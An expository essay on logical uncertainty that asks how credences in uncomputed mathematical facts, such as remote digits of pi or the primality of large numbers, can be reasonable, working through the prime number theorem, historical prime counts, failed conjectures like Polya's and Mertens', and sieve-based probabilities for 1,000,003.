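# Believing the long-run statistics of a mathematical sequence before its individual cases are settled

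## Uncertainty about facts that are already fixed

Nobody has computed the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π, but 10% is a sensible degree of belief that it is a 7. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, starts from this digit and remarks that most people would spread their belief about evenly over the ten possibilities. The digit isn't random, though, and "it is a 7" is already true or false. Computing the digit would end the doubt, but it is far beyond the reach of any current machine. The record in Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) is 314 trillion digits, about 3 × 10¹⁴, which took a single server nearly 110 days.

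Mathematicians are in the same position with prime numbers (whole numbers above 1 divisible only by 1 and themselves). Any thousand-digit number either is prime or is not, yet someone who has not tested it can reasonably put the chance that it is prime at about 1 in 2,300. That figure comes from a rule about how rare primes are among large numbers, which mathematicians trusted for about a century before anyone proved it. How such beliefs can be reasonable needs explaining, because chance played no part in determining the facts.

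### Coins and computations

Whether a particular digit of π is even or odd is already fixed, and so is the upward face of a coin lying under someone's hand. The two differ in what it would take to find out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer running a program that an onlooker knows in full. If the program's input depends on a coin toss the onlooker did not see, no amount of thinking will reveal the output, and somebody has to look at the coin. If the program instead works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, the onlooker already has all the information needed and lacks only the time to reason it through.

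Uncertainty about the coin is empirical, while uncertainty about the digit is *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what follows from things already known. Thinking or computing alone could remove it. Bloom and Demski also call it "uncertainty about computations" in *Logical Uncertainty*. Most practical problems involve both kinds, since people are usually unsure how the world is and what that would imply.

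A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, read as the price at which one would bet. A credence of 0.1 in "the digit is a 7" means treating 10 cents as the fair price, whether buying or selling, for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7 and nothing otherwise. This reading works as well for digits as for coins, because a bet on a digit has a definite winner even if no one has computed the digit yet.

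### Instances and long-run laws

"1,000,003 is prime" is an *instance*, meaning one statement in a sequence ("1 is prime", "2 is prime", and so on), each of which a finite computation would settle. If 1,000,003 had a factor other than itself and 1, it would have a prime factor below 1,001. There are only 168 primes to try, and none of them divides it, so it is prime. The same method would take a finite number of steps for a thousand-digit number, but far too many to carry out.

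A *long-run law* is a statement about the limiting behaviour of the whole sequence. It usually concerns a *density*, the share of numbers with some property, either near a given size or in the limit. For π, the natural law would be that 7s make up a tenth of the digits in the long run. That is, if c(n) counts the 7s among the first n digits, then c(n)/n → 1/10 as n grows. Nobody had proved this when Yuan wrote. It would follow from the normality of π in base 10 (the claim that all blocks of digits of the same length appear equally often), which Yuan called a wide open problem.

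For the primes there is a proof. Write π(x) for the number of primes up to x, a traditional notation that has nothing to do with the number π, so that π(10) = 4, counting 2, 3, 5 and 7. The *prime number theorem* is the statement

π(x) / (x / ln x) → 1 as x → ∞,

where ln is the natural logarithm. In plain words, about one number in every ln N is prime among numbers near N. To get from the count to the neighbourhood, take the primes between N and 1.01N: subtracting one count from the other shows that their number, divided by 0.01N / ln N, also tends to 1. The logarithm grows by about 2.3 with each extra digit, so the primes thin out slowly. Roughly one in 2,300 numbers of up to a thousand digits is prime, and roughly one in 4,600 of up to two thousand. The share goes on falling towards zero, and this is why the useful density for primes is the share at a given size.

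Jacques Hadamard and Charles Jean de la Vallée Poussin independently proved the theorem in 1896. By his own recollection, Carl Friedrich Gauss had come to believe in this density as a teenager, about a century earlier. Yuan notes that the theorem also makes 1/ln N a reasonable guess, before trying any divisors, at the probability that a large number N is prime. For 1,000,003, this is about 7%. Anyone who then works through the 168 divisions should move from 7% to certainty, without learning anything new about the outside world.

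### Why ordinary probability theory leaves no room for this

The trouble is that the usual laws of probability do not permit the 7%, or the 10% for the digit of π. Yuan states these laws, for credences in mathematical statements, as three conditions. Write P(A) for the credence in A. A *coherent assignment* is one where:

1. P(⊤) = 1, where ⊤ stands for any statement that is true by logic alone.
2. If A and B are equivalent, then P(A) = P(B).
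3. P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

The axioms of arithmetic also get credence 1, so "equivalent" means equivalent given those axioms. The conditions look mild. For example, substituting ⊤ for A in the last one gives P(B) + P(not B) = 1, which nobody would want to give up.

Now let B be "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and suppose B is true. Garrabrant and colleagues use this digit to show what goes wrong. Their argument, with the small steps filled in, is as follows.

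1. A finite computation settles B, so if B is true it is a theorem of arithmetic.
2. A conditional with a provable conclusion is itself provable, whatever its premise. So "if 1+1=2, then B" is also a theorem.
3. Hence "1+1=2" is equivalent to "1+1=2 and B", and the two must have the same probability.
4. B cannot be less probable than "1+1=2 and B", because P(B) is the sum of that probability and another that is at least 0.
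5. So P(B) is at least P(1+1=2), which is 1.

If B is false, "not B" is the theorem, so the same steps give it probability 1 and P(B) is 0. The credence of 10% is wrong in either case. "1+1=2" is only a vivid example, and any other theorem would work. A coherent assignment gives probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every refutable statement, however long the shortest proof is.

The name for this demand is *logical omniscience*, already knowing every consequence of what one believes. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good. In a short section on mathematical theorems, Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, considered the statement that the millionth figure of π is a 7. By his own axioms its probability was 1 or 0, while for betting purposes it was natural to say about 1/10, and he conceded that his theory,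 like most others, "forces us to reject this judgment". Good did not think the matter merely academic. Chess players and applied mathematicians, he pointed out, save time by relying on statements that they consider very likely and have not proved. (His millionth figure now lies far inside the computed stretch of π. Arithmetic has removed the uncertainty he was writing about.)

Obeying the conditions would be expensive as well as difficult. The statistician Leonard Savage observed that a person who had to risk money on a remote digit of π would need to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied in 1967 that this problem has little to do with π and arises wherever one statement is a logical consequence of others.

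A coherent reasoner cannot learn by thinking. In a comment under Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield imagines someone who is 50% sure of a formula they have worked out for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its top cut off. A friend points out that with the height set to zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the formula was wrong and would pass this check anyway. The credence that it would pass was then 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising credences on evidence, raises the credence in the formula to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. Checks like this are ordinary in mathematics, but a coherent reasoner could not learn from one, because it would have given both "the formula is right" and "the formula passes" a credence of 1 or 0 from the start.

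Bloom and Demski show that the incoherence of keeping the 10% spreads to other credences. Suppose a bettor gives credence 0.5 to the 10¹⁰⁰th digit being odd and 0.5 to its being even, and let Q be whichever of these two statements is false. A false mathematical statement logically implies anything, including "I will win $1 billion". Since the bettor gives Q credence 0.5, they should give at least 0.5 to winning the billion and pay up to $500 million for the bet. This conclusion is absurd, but the argument uses a refutation of Q, which the bettor doesn't have. They can't even tell which parity Q is. This suggests applying the coherence rules only where the reasoner has seen the relevant proof. Good proposed an axiom of this kind, the first of several weakened forms of coherence. Garrabrant and colleagues object that such a rule leaves open what the credence should be before the proof arrives,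 which is when a reasoner needs one.

The traditional defence of coherence does not help much either. This is the *Dutch book* argument that whoever breaks the laws of probability will accept a set of bets guaranteed to lose money. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) cites Ellery Eells for the point that, with logical facts, a bookmaker needs only to know one that the bettor does not. A bookmaker who has computed the digit and found a 4 can sell tickets on 7 at 10 cents without ever having to pay out. But a bookmaker who has peeked at the coin can do the same, and nobody concludes that 50% was an irrational credence in heads. The two cases differ only if "guaranteed" means guaranteed by logic, and then the argument presupposes the omniscience it was meant to justify.

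Coherence allows uncertainty about some mathematical statements, but not the kind in question here. Yuan reports a theorem, probably due to Haim Gaifman, that every coherent assignment amounts to a probability distribution over *models*, the structures in which all the axioms hold. A statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute is true in some models and false in others, so it can have an intermediate credence. The standard example is the statement that arithmetic is consistent, if the axioms are those of arithmetic itself. But the axioms are enough to compute any digit of π or determine whether a particular number is prime, so the answers are the same in every model.

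### The gap between a law and its instances

Someone without omniscience has to work from what is at hand: some instances already computed, and perhaps a law. Neither determines the other.

If the share of yeses in a sequence of yeses and noes tends to a limit, changing a fixed number k of terms leaves that limit the same. The number of yeses among the first n terms changes by at most k, so their share changes by at most k/n, which goes to zero as n grows. All 314 trillion known digits of π could therefore be different without affecting the long-run frequency of 7s. Those digits are also compatible with any long-run frequency of 7s. For example, a number could match π in every known place and contain no 7s afterwards. So finitely many terms can neither prove nor refute a claim about a limit.

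The same is true of the prime number theorem. If k numbers are added to or removed from the set of primes, π(x) changes by at most k, while x / ln x grows without bound, so the ratio still tends to 1. The theorem therefore doesn't determine whether any particular number N is prime, because a set that differed from the primes only at N would also satisfy it. A law can still hold even after infinitely many changes. Changing the digits of π at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and every later square affects at most √n of the first n digits, a share that tends to 0 as n grows.

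A limit alone also doesn't determine how quickly a sequence approaches it. The prime number theorem implies that the ratio of the nth prime to n ln n approaches 1 as n grows, but at n = 2 × 10¹⁷, n ln n is still about 6.4% less than the nth prime.

In the logician's sense, the prime number theorem implies that 1,000,003 is prime, for the same trivial reason that 1+1=2 does. The theorem leaves individual cases open only when they are considered simply as entries in a sequence of yeses and noes, which is how anyone who has not done the computations must see them.

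People often confuse two kinds of belief. One is a single credence in the law itself, such as "π(x) / (x / ln x) tends to 1". The other is a set of credences in its instances, such as credence 1/ln N in "N is prime" for every large untested N. A reasoner can have either without the other. An omniscient reasoner would be certain of the prime number theorem but would never use the credence 1/ln N, because it would assign 0 or 1 to every instance. Conversely, Yuan's readers assign a 10% chance to each remote digit of π being 7, without a proof that 7s have a long-run frequency.

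Doubt about the long-run frequencies of the digits in π need not change the probability that a particular uncomputed digit is 7. Suppose someone is only 60% sure that each digit fills a tenth of the places. The other 40% covers the possibilities that some digits are more common than others or that the frequencies never settle down. Without any reason to think 7 is favoured or disfavoured in those cases, they should give it a probability of 10% there too, so its overall probability is still 10% rather than 6%.

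The two beliefs are also tested differently. A finite computation settles a bet on an instance, so someone who prices many such bets builds up a record of gains and losses. Only a proof or disproof can settle a bet on the law, however many cases are counted. The proofs of 1896 made the prime number theorem certain, but someone already using 1/ln N as the price of a bet that an untested number N is prime had no reason to change it.

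## Evidence from instances already counted

Until 1896, mathematicians who believed in the density 1/ln N did so mostly because of counts. Gauss recalled in 1849 that he had taken up the question in 1792 or 1793, aged 15 or 16. He counted the primes in successive blocks of a thousand numbers and noticed that their share fell like 1/ln N. Adrien-Marie Legendre used the factor tables of Anton Felkel and Jurij Vega. In 1797 or 1798 he proposed that the number of primes up to x is about x / (A ln x + B), without specifying the two constants, and by 1808 he had chosen A = 1 and B = −1.08366.

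Gauss's observation leads to a slightly different formula. If the density near t is 1/ln t, then adding up these densities as far as x should give the number of primes up to x. Written as an integral, the total is the *logarithmic integral*

li(x) = ∫₀ˣ dt / ln t,

with a standard convention for the point t = 1, where 1/ln t is infinite. The actual counts compare with the three formulas as follows.

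| x | Primes up to x | x / ln x | Legendre's formula | li(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,229 | 1,086 | 1,231 | 1,246 |
| 100,000 | 9,592 | 8,686 | 9,588 | 9,630 |
| 1,000,000 | 78,498 | 72,382 | 78,543 | 78,628 |
| 10,000,000 | 664,579 | 620,421 | 665,140 | 664,918 |
| 100,000,000 | 5,761,455 | 5,428,681 | 5,768,004 | 5,762,209 |

The formula x / ln x underestimates the number of primes below one million by 7.8% because it applies the density of primes near x, where they are scarcest, to every number up to x. The logarithmic integral avoids this mistake and is about 130 too high, an error of less than 0.2%. The ratio of any two of the three formulas tends to 1 as x grows, so if one of them has the right limiting ratio to the prime count, they all do.

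Legendre's formula is the most accurate of the three up to a million, but he had chosen its constant, 1.08366, to fit the tables. At ten million li(x) is already closer, and at 100 million Legendre's error is more than eight times as large as li(x)'s. Legendre had inferred the right density from the tables, but de la Vallée Poussin showed in 1899 that the constant that works best in the long run is exactly 1.

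Around 1850 Pafnuty Chebyshev proved that the ratio of π(x) to x / ln x stays between 0.92129 and 1.10555 for large enough x, and that if the ratio has a limit, the limit is 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the primes with the zeros of the zeta function, a function of a complex variable. Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin used that connection in 1896 to prove that the limit exists.

### From the counts to the law

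Someone in 1890 could have argued for the law like this:

1. In every range that anyone has counted, li(x) is close to the number of primes, and the relative error shrinks as x grows.
2. li(x) is a simple formula, and nobody adjusted a constant to make it fit. If the density followed some other law, so close a fit would be unlikely.
3. The primes beyond the tables continue the trend inside them.
4. So the density of primes near N is probably 1/ln N in the limit as well.

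Premise 1 is arithmetic. Premise 2 follows a pattern that the mathematician George Pólya described in 1954: if A implies B, B is very improbable in itself, and B turns out to be true, then A becomes much more credible. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, derives this from Bayes' theorem. When A implies B,

P(A given B) = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B given not A) × P(not A)).

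Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.3 in the law and thinks the fit had a 1% chance of arising under some other law. Seeing the fit raises their credence to 0.3 / 0.307, or about 98%. If they think the fit had a 90% chance of arising anyway, their credence rises only to about 32%. The size of the increase depends mostly on how surprising the evidence would be if the law were false. Gowers calls such reasoning "pseudo-Bayesian" because mathematicians seldom put numbers on these judgements and Bayes' theorem doesn't supply the starting credences.

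A limit is compatible with any counts below a million, so the law does not strictly imply the fit. The hypothesis tested with the formula must therefore be stronger, namely that the density is already near 1/ln N at modest sizes and stays near it. Premise 3 supplies this stronger assumption, which the tables cannot establish. Suppose the true density were 1/ln N multiplied by 1 + 0.00001 ln ln N. The extra factor grows without limit, yet it would change the count at 100 million by fewer than 200 primes, which is well within the existing discrepancy. Chebyshev's bounds excluded a drift of this kind. After 1850, the law could fail only if the ratio fluctuated forever without settling.

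### Are small numbers a fair sample?

All the numbers in any table are small compared with those left out, and philosophers have argued over how much this matters. Paseau (2021), in *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias*, compares checking a claim about whole numbers for every case up to 4 × 10¹⁸ with checking the identity sin²θ + cos²θ = 1 for 4 × 10¹⁸ angles picked at random from the full circle. He thinks most people with some mathematics will find the evidence about angles stronger, because the angles come from all over the range and the whole numbers come from one end.

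The philosopher Alan Baker turned this worry into an argument in 2007 and restated it step by step in a later paper, *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics*. People can check only numbers that they can write down, which leaves infinitely many that nobody will ever sample. Size is known to affect the properties of numbers. For example, primes, squares and Fibonacci numbers are all much rarer between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁰ + 100 than between 200 and 300. Any sample is therefore biased, and Baker concluded in 2007 that checked cases should add nothing to anyone's confidence in a claim about all numbers. He was following Gottlob Frege, who wrote in 1884 that position in the number series matters, unlike position in space.

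Baker's own example of the primes shows how a density claim partly avoids the objection. Primes are much rarer near 10¹⁰ than near 200, but the formula 1/ln N describes how their share changes with size, so relying on it does not require assuming that large numbers resemble small ones in this respect. The objection must instead be that the trend itself might change somewhere beyond the numbers we can check.

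A common reply is that observations in physics also come from a small region of space and time near us, and people accept them. Paseau doubts that this will move a sceptic. The two cases have differences as well as similarities, and mathematicians are wary of bare lists of checked instances in arithmetic. Baker adds that there is prior reason to think that a number's being small affects its properties, but none to think that a physical object's being near us affects its properties.

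Paseau's own criticism depends on exactly what the sceptic believes. A sceptic might hold that larger instances are always better evidence than smaller ones. Let p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on be someone's credences that each number in turn has some property, given that all the earlier ones do. Their credence that every number has it is the product p₀ × p₁ × p₂ × …. Suppose this product is above zero and p₀ is 0.99. Then only finitely many of the later factors can be 0.99 or lower, since infinitely many would make the product zero. So the sceptic must be more confident about all but finitely many later cases than about case 0, which is the opposite of what this sceptic believes. A sceptic who thinks that numbers below some bound are peculiar runs into a similar difficulty when the numbers are grouped into blocks. Paseau finds that the argument does not rule out one view, that a sample is weak when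 it comes from a single region, wherever the region lies.

This result applies to claims of the form "every number has the property", which are conjunctions of their instances. A claim about density, such as "the share tends to 1/ln N", doesn't imply any particular instance, so no such product can be formed.

Baker still thinks small numbers are a biased sample, but he now argues that the bias strengthens the evidence. A thousand professional athletes are an unrepresentative sample of humans, but they are a much better test of the claim that no human can run faster than a certain speed than a thousand people chosen at random. He argues that the numbers up to 1,000 are similar, because unusual combinations of properties are concentrated among them. The only numbers that are both squares and Fibonacci numbers are 0, 1 and 144, and 2 is the only even prime. A general claim that survives these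 cases has passed a severe test. This is a good argument for claims about every number, but it gives little support to claims about density, because a few odd cases at the start hardly affect a long-run share.

Gowers's reply seems the most useful. He argues that smallness counts against a sample only when there is some reason to suspect that small cases are unrepresentative, which varies from problem to problem. If a simple quantity attached to networks of n points had a maximum of n − 1 for every n up to 10, he might well find that very convincing. With the zeta function there is a definite reason for caution, because Andrew Odlyzko, who computed zeros near the 10²⁰th, concluded that even these do not represent what happens much higher up.

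### Coincidences and reasons

This leaves open what it means to call a fixed mathematical statement probable. Gowers proposes that such judgements are about whether reasons exist. He starts from a *no-coincidence principle*, the principle that anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence has a reason. Mathematical experience supports it, though nobody has proved it. The argument for a conjecture then often has two parts. First, if the conjecture were false, something that looks like a miracle would have to happen, and it would have to have an explanation. Second, there is probably no such explanation.

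The second part still contains the word "probably", and either there is an explanation or there isn't. Gowers's answer is to treat the supposed miracle as one of a class and ask how often miracles in that class turn out to have explanations. His example is the number e^(π√163), which is

262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…

Someone who knew no number theory would think it extremely unlikely that a number built in this way lay so close to a whole number. That judgement is reasonable for numbers of this general sort, but this one does lie that close. A person who knew that 163 has a rare algebraic property would put the number in a narrower class and be less confident. So the probability assigned to the same number depends on what the reasoner knows.

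This explains the confidence of the 1800s better than simple extrapolation does. For li(x) to approximate the count of primes well in every table and then stop doing so, the distribution of the primes would have to change at some enormous size, and nobody had any idea what could cause that. It also gives a reason to reject artificial rivals, such as the "law" that the density is 1/ln N up to 10¹⁰⁰ and half of that afterwards, which fits every table ever made just as well. Nelson Goodman raised this difficulty for induction in general with his invented colour "grue", which applies to things that are green until some date and blue afterwards. Gowers points out that artificial hypotheses like this can be false without any miracle. The halving law is false if the density simply stays close to 1/ln N beyond 10¹⁰⁰, so the tables give no reason to believe it. He admits that he has no definition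 of "miracle" or "nice formula" that avoids Goodman's problem.

Which formula counts as nice can change with knowledge. Put n points on a circle, join every pair with a straight line, and count the regions inside. One to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, which suggests doubling. But the number of regions can never exceed n⁴, and repeated doubling eventually outgrows any fixed power of n. Once someone knows this, the natural guess is the one polynomial of degree four that fits the five values. It correctly predicts 31 for six points. Gowers suggests a credence of about 75% that the answer is a polynomial, and a one in six chance of getting 31 even if it isn't. Seeing 31 then raises the credence to 18/19. The polynomial also correctly predicts the next value, 57, which raises the credence to around 199/200.

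### Where the instances misled

In every row of the table above, and wherever else anyone has computed both, li(x) is larger than π(x), the number of primes up to x. Jan Büthe proved in 2015 that this holds for every x from 2 to 10¹⁹. Yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the difference between π(x) and li(x) changes sign infinitely often.

Littlewood's proof didn't locate a crossing. The least number at which the count of primes exceeds li(x) is called *Skewes's number*, after his student Stanley Skewes, who gave the first upper bound for it in 1933. That bound was about 10 to the power 10 to the power 10³⁴, and it assumed the *Riemann hypothesis*, the unproved conjecture that every zero of the zeta function, apart from a known series of trivial ones, has real part 1/2. Later work greatly lowered the bound. The count of primes is now known to exceed li(x) for more than 10¹⁵⁰ consecutive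 numbers near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, but nobody knows whether this is the first crossing.

The cause of the long delay is well understood. Riemann's work implies that li(x) approximates the number of primes plus half the number of squares of primes, a third of the cubes, and so on. Half the number of prime squares up to x is about √x / ln x, so li(x) usually exceeds π(x) by roughly this amount. The actual gap varies around this steady excess by a sum of waves, one for each zero of the zeta function. If the Riemann hypothesis is true and the excess is scaled to 1, the largest wave has a height of only about 0.14. Several hundred waves have to peak at nearly the same place to overcome the excess, which happens very rarely.

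In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated how rarely the number of primes up to x exceeds li(x). They assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and also that the heights of the zeros above the real axis satisfy no linear relation with rational coefficients. Neither assumption has been proved. Because the ordinary proportion of numbers x at which this happens does not approach a limit, they used a *logarithmic density*, which weights each number n by 1/n, so that the numbers from 100 to 1,000 together count about as much as those from 1,000 to 10,000. By this measure, the number of primes exceeds li(x) about 0.00000026 of the time, or roughly once in four million.

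Their figure shows that the computations up to 10¹⁹ were very weak evidence for "li(x) is always larger". On the logarithmic scale, the numbers up to 10¹⁹ cover a length of about 44. A set with a density of 0.00000026 would on average occupy about a hundred-thousandth of one unit of that length. Anyone who knew the density should therefore have expected to see no crossings there, even though there are infinitely many overall. In the formula from Bayes' theorem, the chance of the evidence if the conjecture is false was close to 1, so finding no crossings should barely have raised anyone's credence in the conjecture.

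In 1853 Chebyshev noticed a similar imbalance, now called *Chebyshev's bias*. Every prime except 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. In the limit each group contains half of the primes, but the remainder-3 group is nearly always slightly ahead. The remainder-1 group first takes the lead at 26,861. Under the corresponding assumptions about the relatives of the zeta function, Rubinstein and Sarnak found that the remainder-3 group leads about 99.6% of the time on the logarithmic scale. For division by 3, the remainder-2 group leads about 99.9% of the time, and the remainder-1 group first takes the lead at 608,981,813,029. Someone who checked the first 600 billion numbers would therefore have found no exception to the false claim that the remainder-1 group never takes the lead.

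Two well-known conjectures failed in much the same way. In 1919 Pólya counted prime factors with repetition, so that 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. He found that for every n from 2 up to 1,500, at least half of the numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors, and he conjectured in print that this holds for all larger n. Baker describes a heuristic argument for the conjecture, that every prime has an odd number of factors (one), while composites seem equally likely to have an odd or even number. One reason to doubt the conjecture was that it would force linear relations among the heights of the zeros, and Rubinstein and Sarnak later assumed that no such relations exist. C. B. Haselgrove disproved it in 1958 by showing that it fails somewhere below e⁸³², or about 10³⁶¹. The smallest counterexample is 906,150,257.

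The *Mertens conjecture* of 1897 uses a similar count. M(x) is the number of whole numbers up to x with an even number of prime factors minus the number with an odd number, leaving out any number divisible by the square of a prime. Franz Mertens had checked values up to 10,000 and conjectured that M(x) always lies between −√x and √x for x above 1. Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved this in 1985. They proved that M(x)/√x exceeds 1.06 infinitely often, without identifying any particular x. Computations up to 10¹⁶ have found no counterexample.

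### The digits of π

The digits of π are a different kind of test, because there is no trend to extrapolate. If π is normal, the expected share of each digit is the same from start to finish. The first million decimals contain 99,800 sevens, while random digits would be expected to contain 100,000, give or take about 300. The digit furthest from its expected count is 6, with 99,548. A standard test of all ten digits together is to square each deviation, divide by the expected 100,000 and add up the results. The total is about 5.5. Random digits would give 9 on average, and a total above 17 about one time in twenty.

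In 2016 Peter Trueb did a similar count over a far longer stretch. He computed about 22.4 trillion decimals of π and counted how often each block of one, two or three digits appeared. All the frequencies were consistent with normality. Normality was still unproved when Gowers wrote in 2023, and mathematicians could not even rule out that every digit of π is 0 or 1 from some point on.

Mathematicians are nevertheless extremely confident that π is normal, and more confident of it, by Gowers's account, than of the Riemann hypothesis, to which he would give at least 90%. He reasons that a bias in the digits would need a cause, and nearly every cause he can imagine would produce a visible bias within the first million digits. For normality to fail only beyond the 314 trillion digits now known, a pattern would have to begin late, and it is hard to imagine a proof that a bias appears after that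 point. This differs from the case of e^(π√163), where a pattern of twelve 9s in a row starts early and then stops. Size bias is also less of a concern for π, since nobody has a reason to think that its early digits differ from later ones, and base 10 seems to have nothing to do with π.

### Shares against "always" and "never"

The conjectures of Pólya and Mertens are false, but each has a related claim about density that is true. The share of numbers with an odd number of prime factors tends to one half. M(x)/x tends to 0, which means that products of an even number of distinct primes and products of an odd number are equally common in the long run. Both facts are equivalent to the prime number theorem. The conjectures failed because they concerned fluctuations on the scale of √x in totals over x numbers. Since √x/x tends to 0, a fluctuation of that size can change sign or break a bound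 without affecting the limiting share.

Counting is well suited to measuring shares. The count of primes below a million could have been almost any number, and it was within 0.2% of li(x). If the density had been even 1% different, the count would have been off by hundreds. Counting is weaker evidence that li(x) is larger than the number of primes, because each comparison gives only a yes or a no, and the answers at neighbouring numbers are hardly independent. Once li(x) is larger by 130, it stays larger until that whole difference has closed, so a million comparisons may amount to only a few real tests.

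A single exception also refutes a claim of "always" or "never", while any finite number of exceptions leaves a density unchanged. Paseau mentions the conjecture that no odd number is perfect, meaning equal to the sum of its smaller divisors. Pascal Ochem and Michaël Rao proved in 2012 that any odd perfect number must be larger than 10¹⁵⁰⁰. Paseau thinks there is specific reason to believe the early cases of this conjecture are easy ones, so their agreement with it counts for less.

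Belief in a density can even be a reason to expect that a pattern not yet seen will eventually appear. In the first 700 decimals of π, no digit occurs six times in a row, but a run of six 9s begins a few dozen places later. The run comes surprisingly early, but if π is normal, one had to appear eventually, because every block of six digits should turn up about once in a million places.

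## Splitting "n is prime" into divisibility conditions

The counts show that about one number in every ln N is prime near N, but not why a logarithm appears. One way to find out is to break "n is prime" into smaller statements. If a number n above 1 is not prime, it is a product of two smaller numbers, one of which is no larger than √n. Any prime factor of that number also divides n. So n is prime exactly when no prime up to √n divides it. For 1,000,003, these are the 168 primes up to 997, so "1,000,003 is prime" is equivalent to "2 does not divide it, 3 does not divide it", and so on up to 997.

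Each condition takes a single division to check and has an exact density. Every pth number is a multiple of p, so the remaining share, 1 − 1/p, passes the test for p. Half of all numbers pass the test for 2, two thirds the test for 3, and 996 in 997 the test for 997. The hard part is combining these shares into the share that passes every test.

### Where independence is exact

Two conditions are *independent* if the share of numbers that meet both is the product of the separate shares. The Chinese remainder theorem implies that divisibility conditions for a fixed list of primes are independent. Okounkov (2022), in *Rhymes in primes*, traces the theorem to the *Sunzi Suanjing*, a third-century treatise.

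Dividing a number by the primes 2, 3 and 5 gives one of 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 possible combinations of remainders. Two numbers with the same combination differ by a multiple of 2, of 3 and of 5, and so by a multiple of 30. Any 30 consecutive numbers therefore have different combinations, and since there are only 30 combinations, each occurs exactly once. A number is divisible by none of the three primes if all its remainders are nonzero, which is true of 1 × 2 × 4 = 8 combinations. So exactly 8 of any 30 consecutive numbers are divisible by none of these primes, a proportion of 8/30 = 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5.

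The same argument works for any finite list of primes, with a period equal to their product. For the six primes up to 13, the period is 30,030. Among any 30,030 consecutive numbers, exactly 5,760 (19.2%) pass all six tests.

The theorem covers only whole periods. Snell's *Chance in the Primes* compares the numbers up to 12 with the numbers up to 13. Of the first 12, half are multiples of 2, a third are multiples of 3 and a sixth are multiples of both, so the product rule is exact. Of the first 13, the shares are 6/13, 4/13 and 2/13, and the product 6/13 × 4/13 is 24/169, slightly less than 2/13, which is 26/169.

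When there are few primes and the range is long, an incomplete period hardly affects the count. In notes on sieve methods, the mathematician Kevin Ford bounds the error with a method that goes back to Legendre in 1808. To count the numbers up to x that pass, we start from x and subtract the number of multiples of each prime. This removes the multiples of 6, 10 and so on twice, so we add them back, then correct for the products of three primes, and continue with larger products. With k primes the sum has 2ᵏ terms, and rounding changes each by less than 1. The count is therefore within 2ᵏ of x times the product of the shares.

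For six primes the error is below 64, which is negligible among a million numbers. For the 20 primes up to 71 the error bound is 1,048,576, which is more than the million numbers. Ford applies the method only to primes up to ln x, which is 13.8 for a million and so allows only the six primes up to 13. This proves only that there are at most about 0.56x / ln ln x primes up to x, a much weaker statement than the prime number theorem. For all 168 primes up to 997, the period has 416 digits, so the first million numbers are a minute part of it.

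### The odds for 1,000,003, one test at a time

Before anyone divides 1,000,003 by anything, the density 1/ln N gives a credence of about 7.2% that it is prime. Suppose someone then notices that it is odd. Every prime of this size is odd, and half of all numbers are, so by Bayes' theorem

P(prime given odd) = P(odd given prime) × P(prime) / P(odd) = 1 × 0.0724 / 0.5 = 0.145.

Passing the test for 3 multiplies the credence by another 3/2, and in general passing the test for p multiplies it by p/(p − 1). Since 1,000,003 passes every test, the credence that it is prime rises with each one.

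| Tests passed | Product of the shares | Credence that 1,000,003 is prime |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 50% | 14.5% |
| 2 and 3 | 33.3% | 21.7% |
| up to 5 | 26.7% | 27.1% |
| up to 7 | 22.9% | 31.7% |
| up to 11 | 20.8% | 34.8% |
| up to 13 | 19.2% | 37.7% |
| up to 97 | 12.0% | 60.2% |
| up to 997 | 8.1% | 89.4% |

The tests for divisibility by the six primes up to 13 are exactly independent over a stretch of 30,030 consecutive numbers. In such a stretch near a million, exactly 5,760 numbers pass all six tests. If 7.24% of the stretch is prime, it contains about 2,174 primes, all among those 5,760, so about 37.7% of the numbers that pass are prime. Only the density of primes in the stretch is uncertain.

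The number 1,000,001 also passes all 25 tests up to 97, so someone working through the list would again be about 60% sure that it was prime. It fails the next test, because it equals 101 × 9,901. The 60% was still reasonable, since about two in five numbers of about this size that pass these 25 tests are composite.

The last row is wrong. A number near a million that has passed all 168 tests is certainly prime, but the multiplication gives it a more than 10% chance of being composite.

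### Why the multiplication stops short of certainty

The explanation depends on how fast the product of the shares shrinks as the list of primes grows. Okounkov gives the classical argument, which also shows where the logarithm comes from. The reciprocal of the share 1 − 1/p is the sum 1 + 1/p + 1/p² + …. Multiplying these sums together for all primes up to x gives the sum of 1/n over all numbers n with no prime factor above x, each counted once because every whole number factors into primes in only one way. These include every number up to x, so the total is at least 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/x, which is larger than ln x. The product of the shares is therefore smaller than 1/ln x.

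Franz Mertens, whose later conjecture about √x turned out to be false, found the exact rate in 1874. *Mertens' prime product formula, dissected* (2020) describes it as the third of three results in a celebrated paper. *Mertens' third theorem* is

∏ (1 − 1/p) ~ e^(−γ) / ln x, the product running over all primes p up to x,

where "~" means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. The constant γ = 0.5772… is the limit of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n − ln n, and e^(−γ) is about 0.5615.

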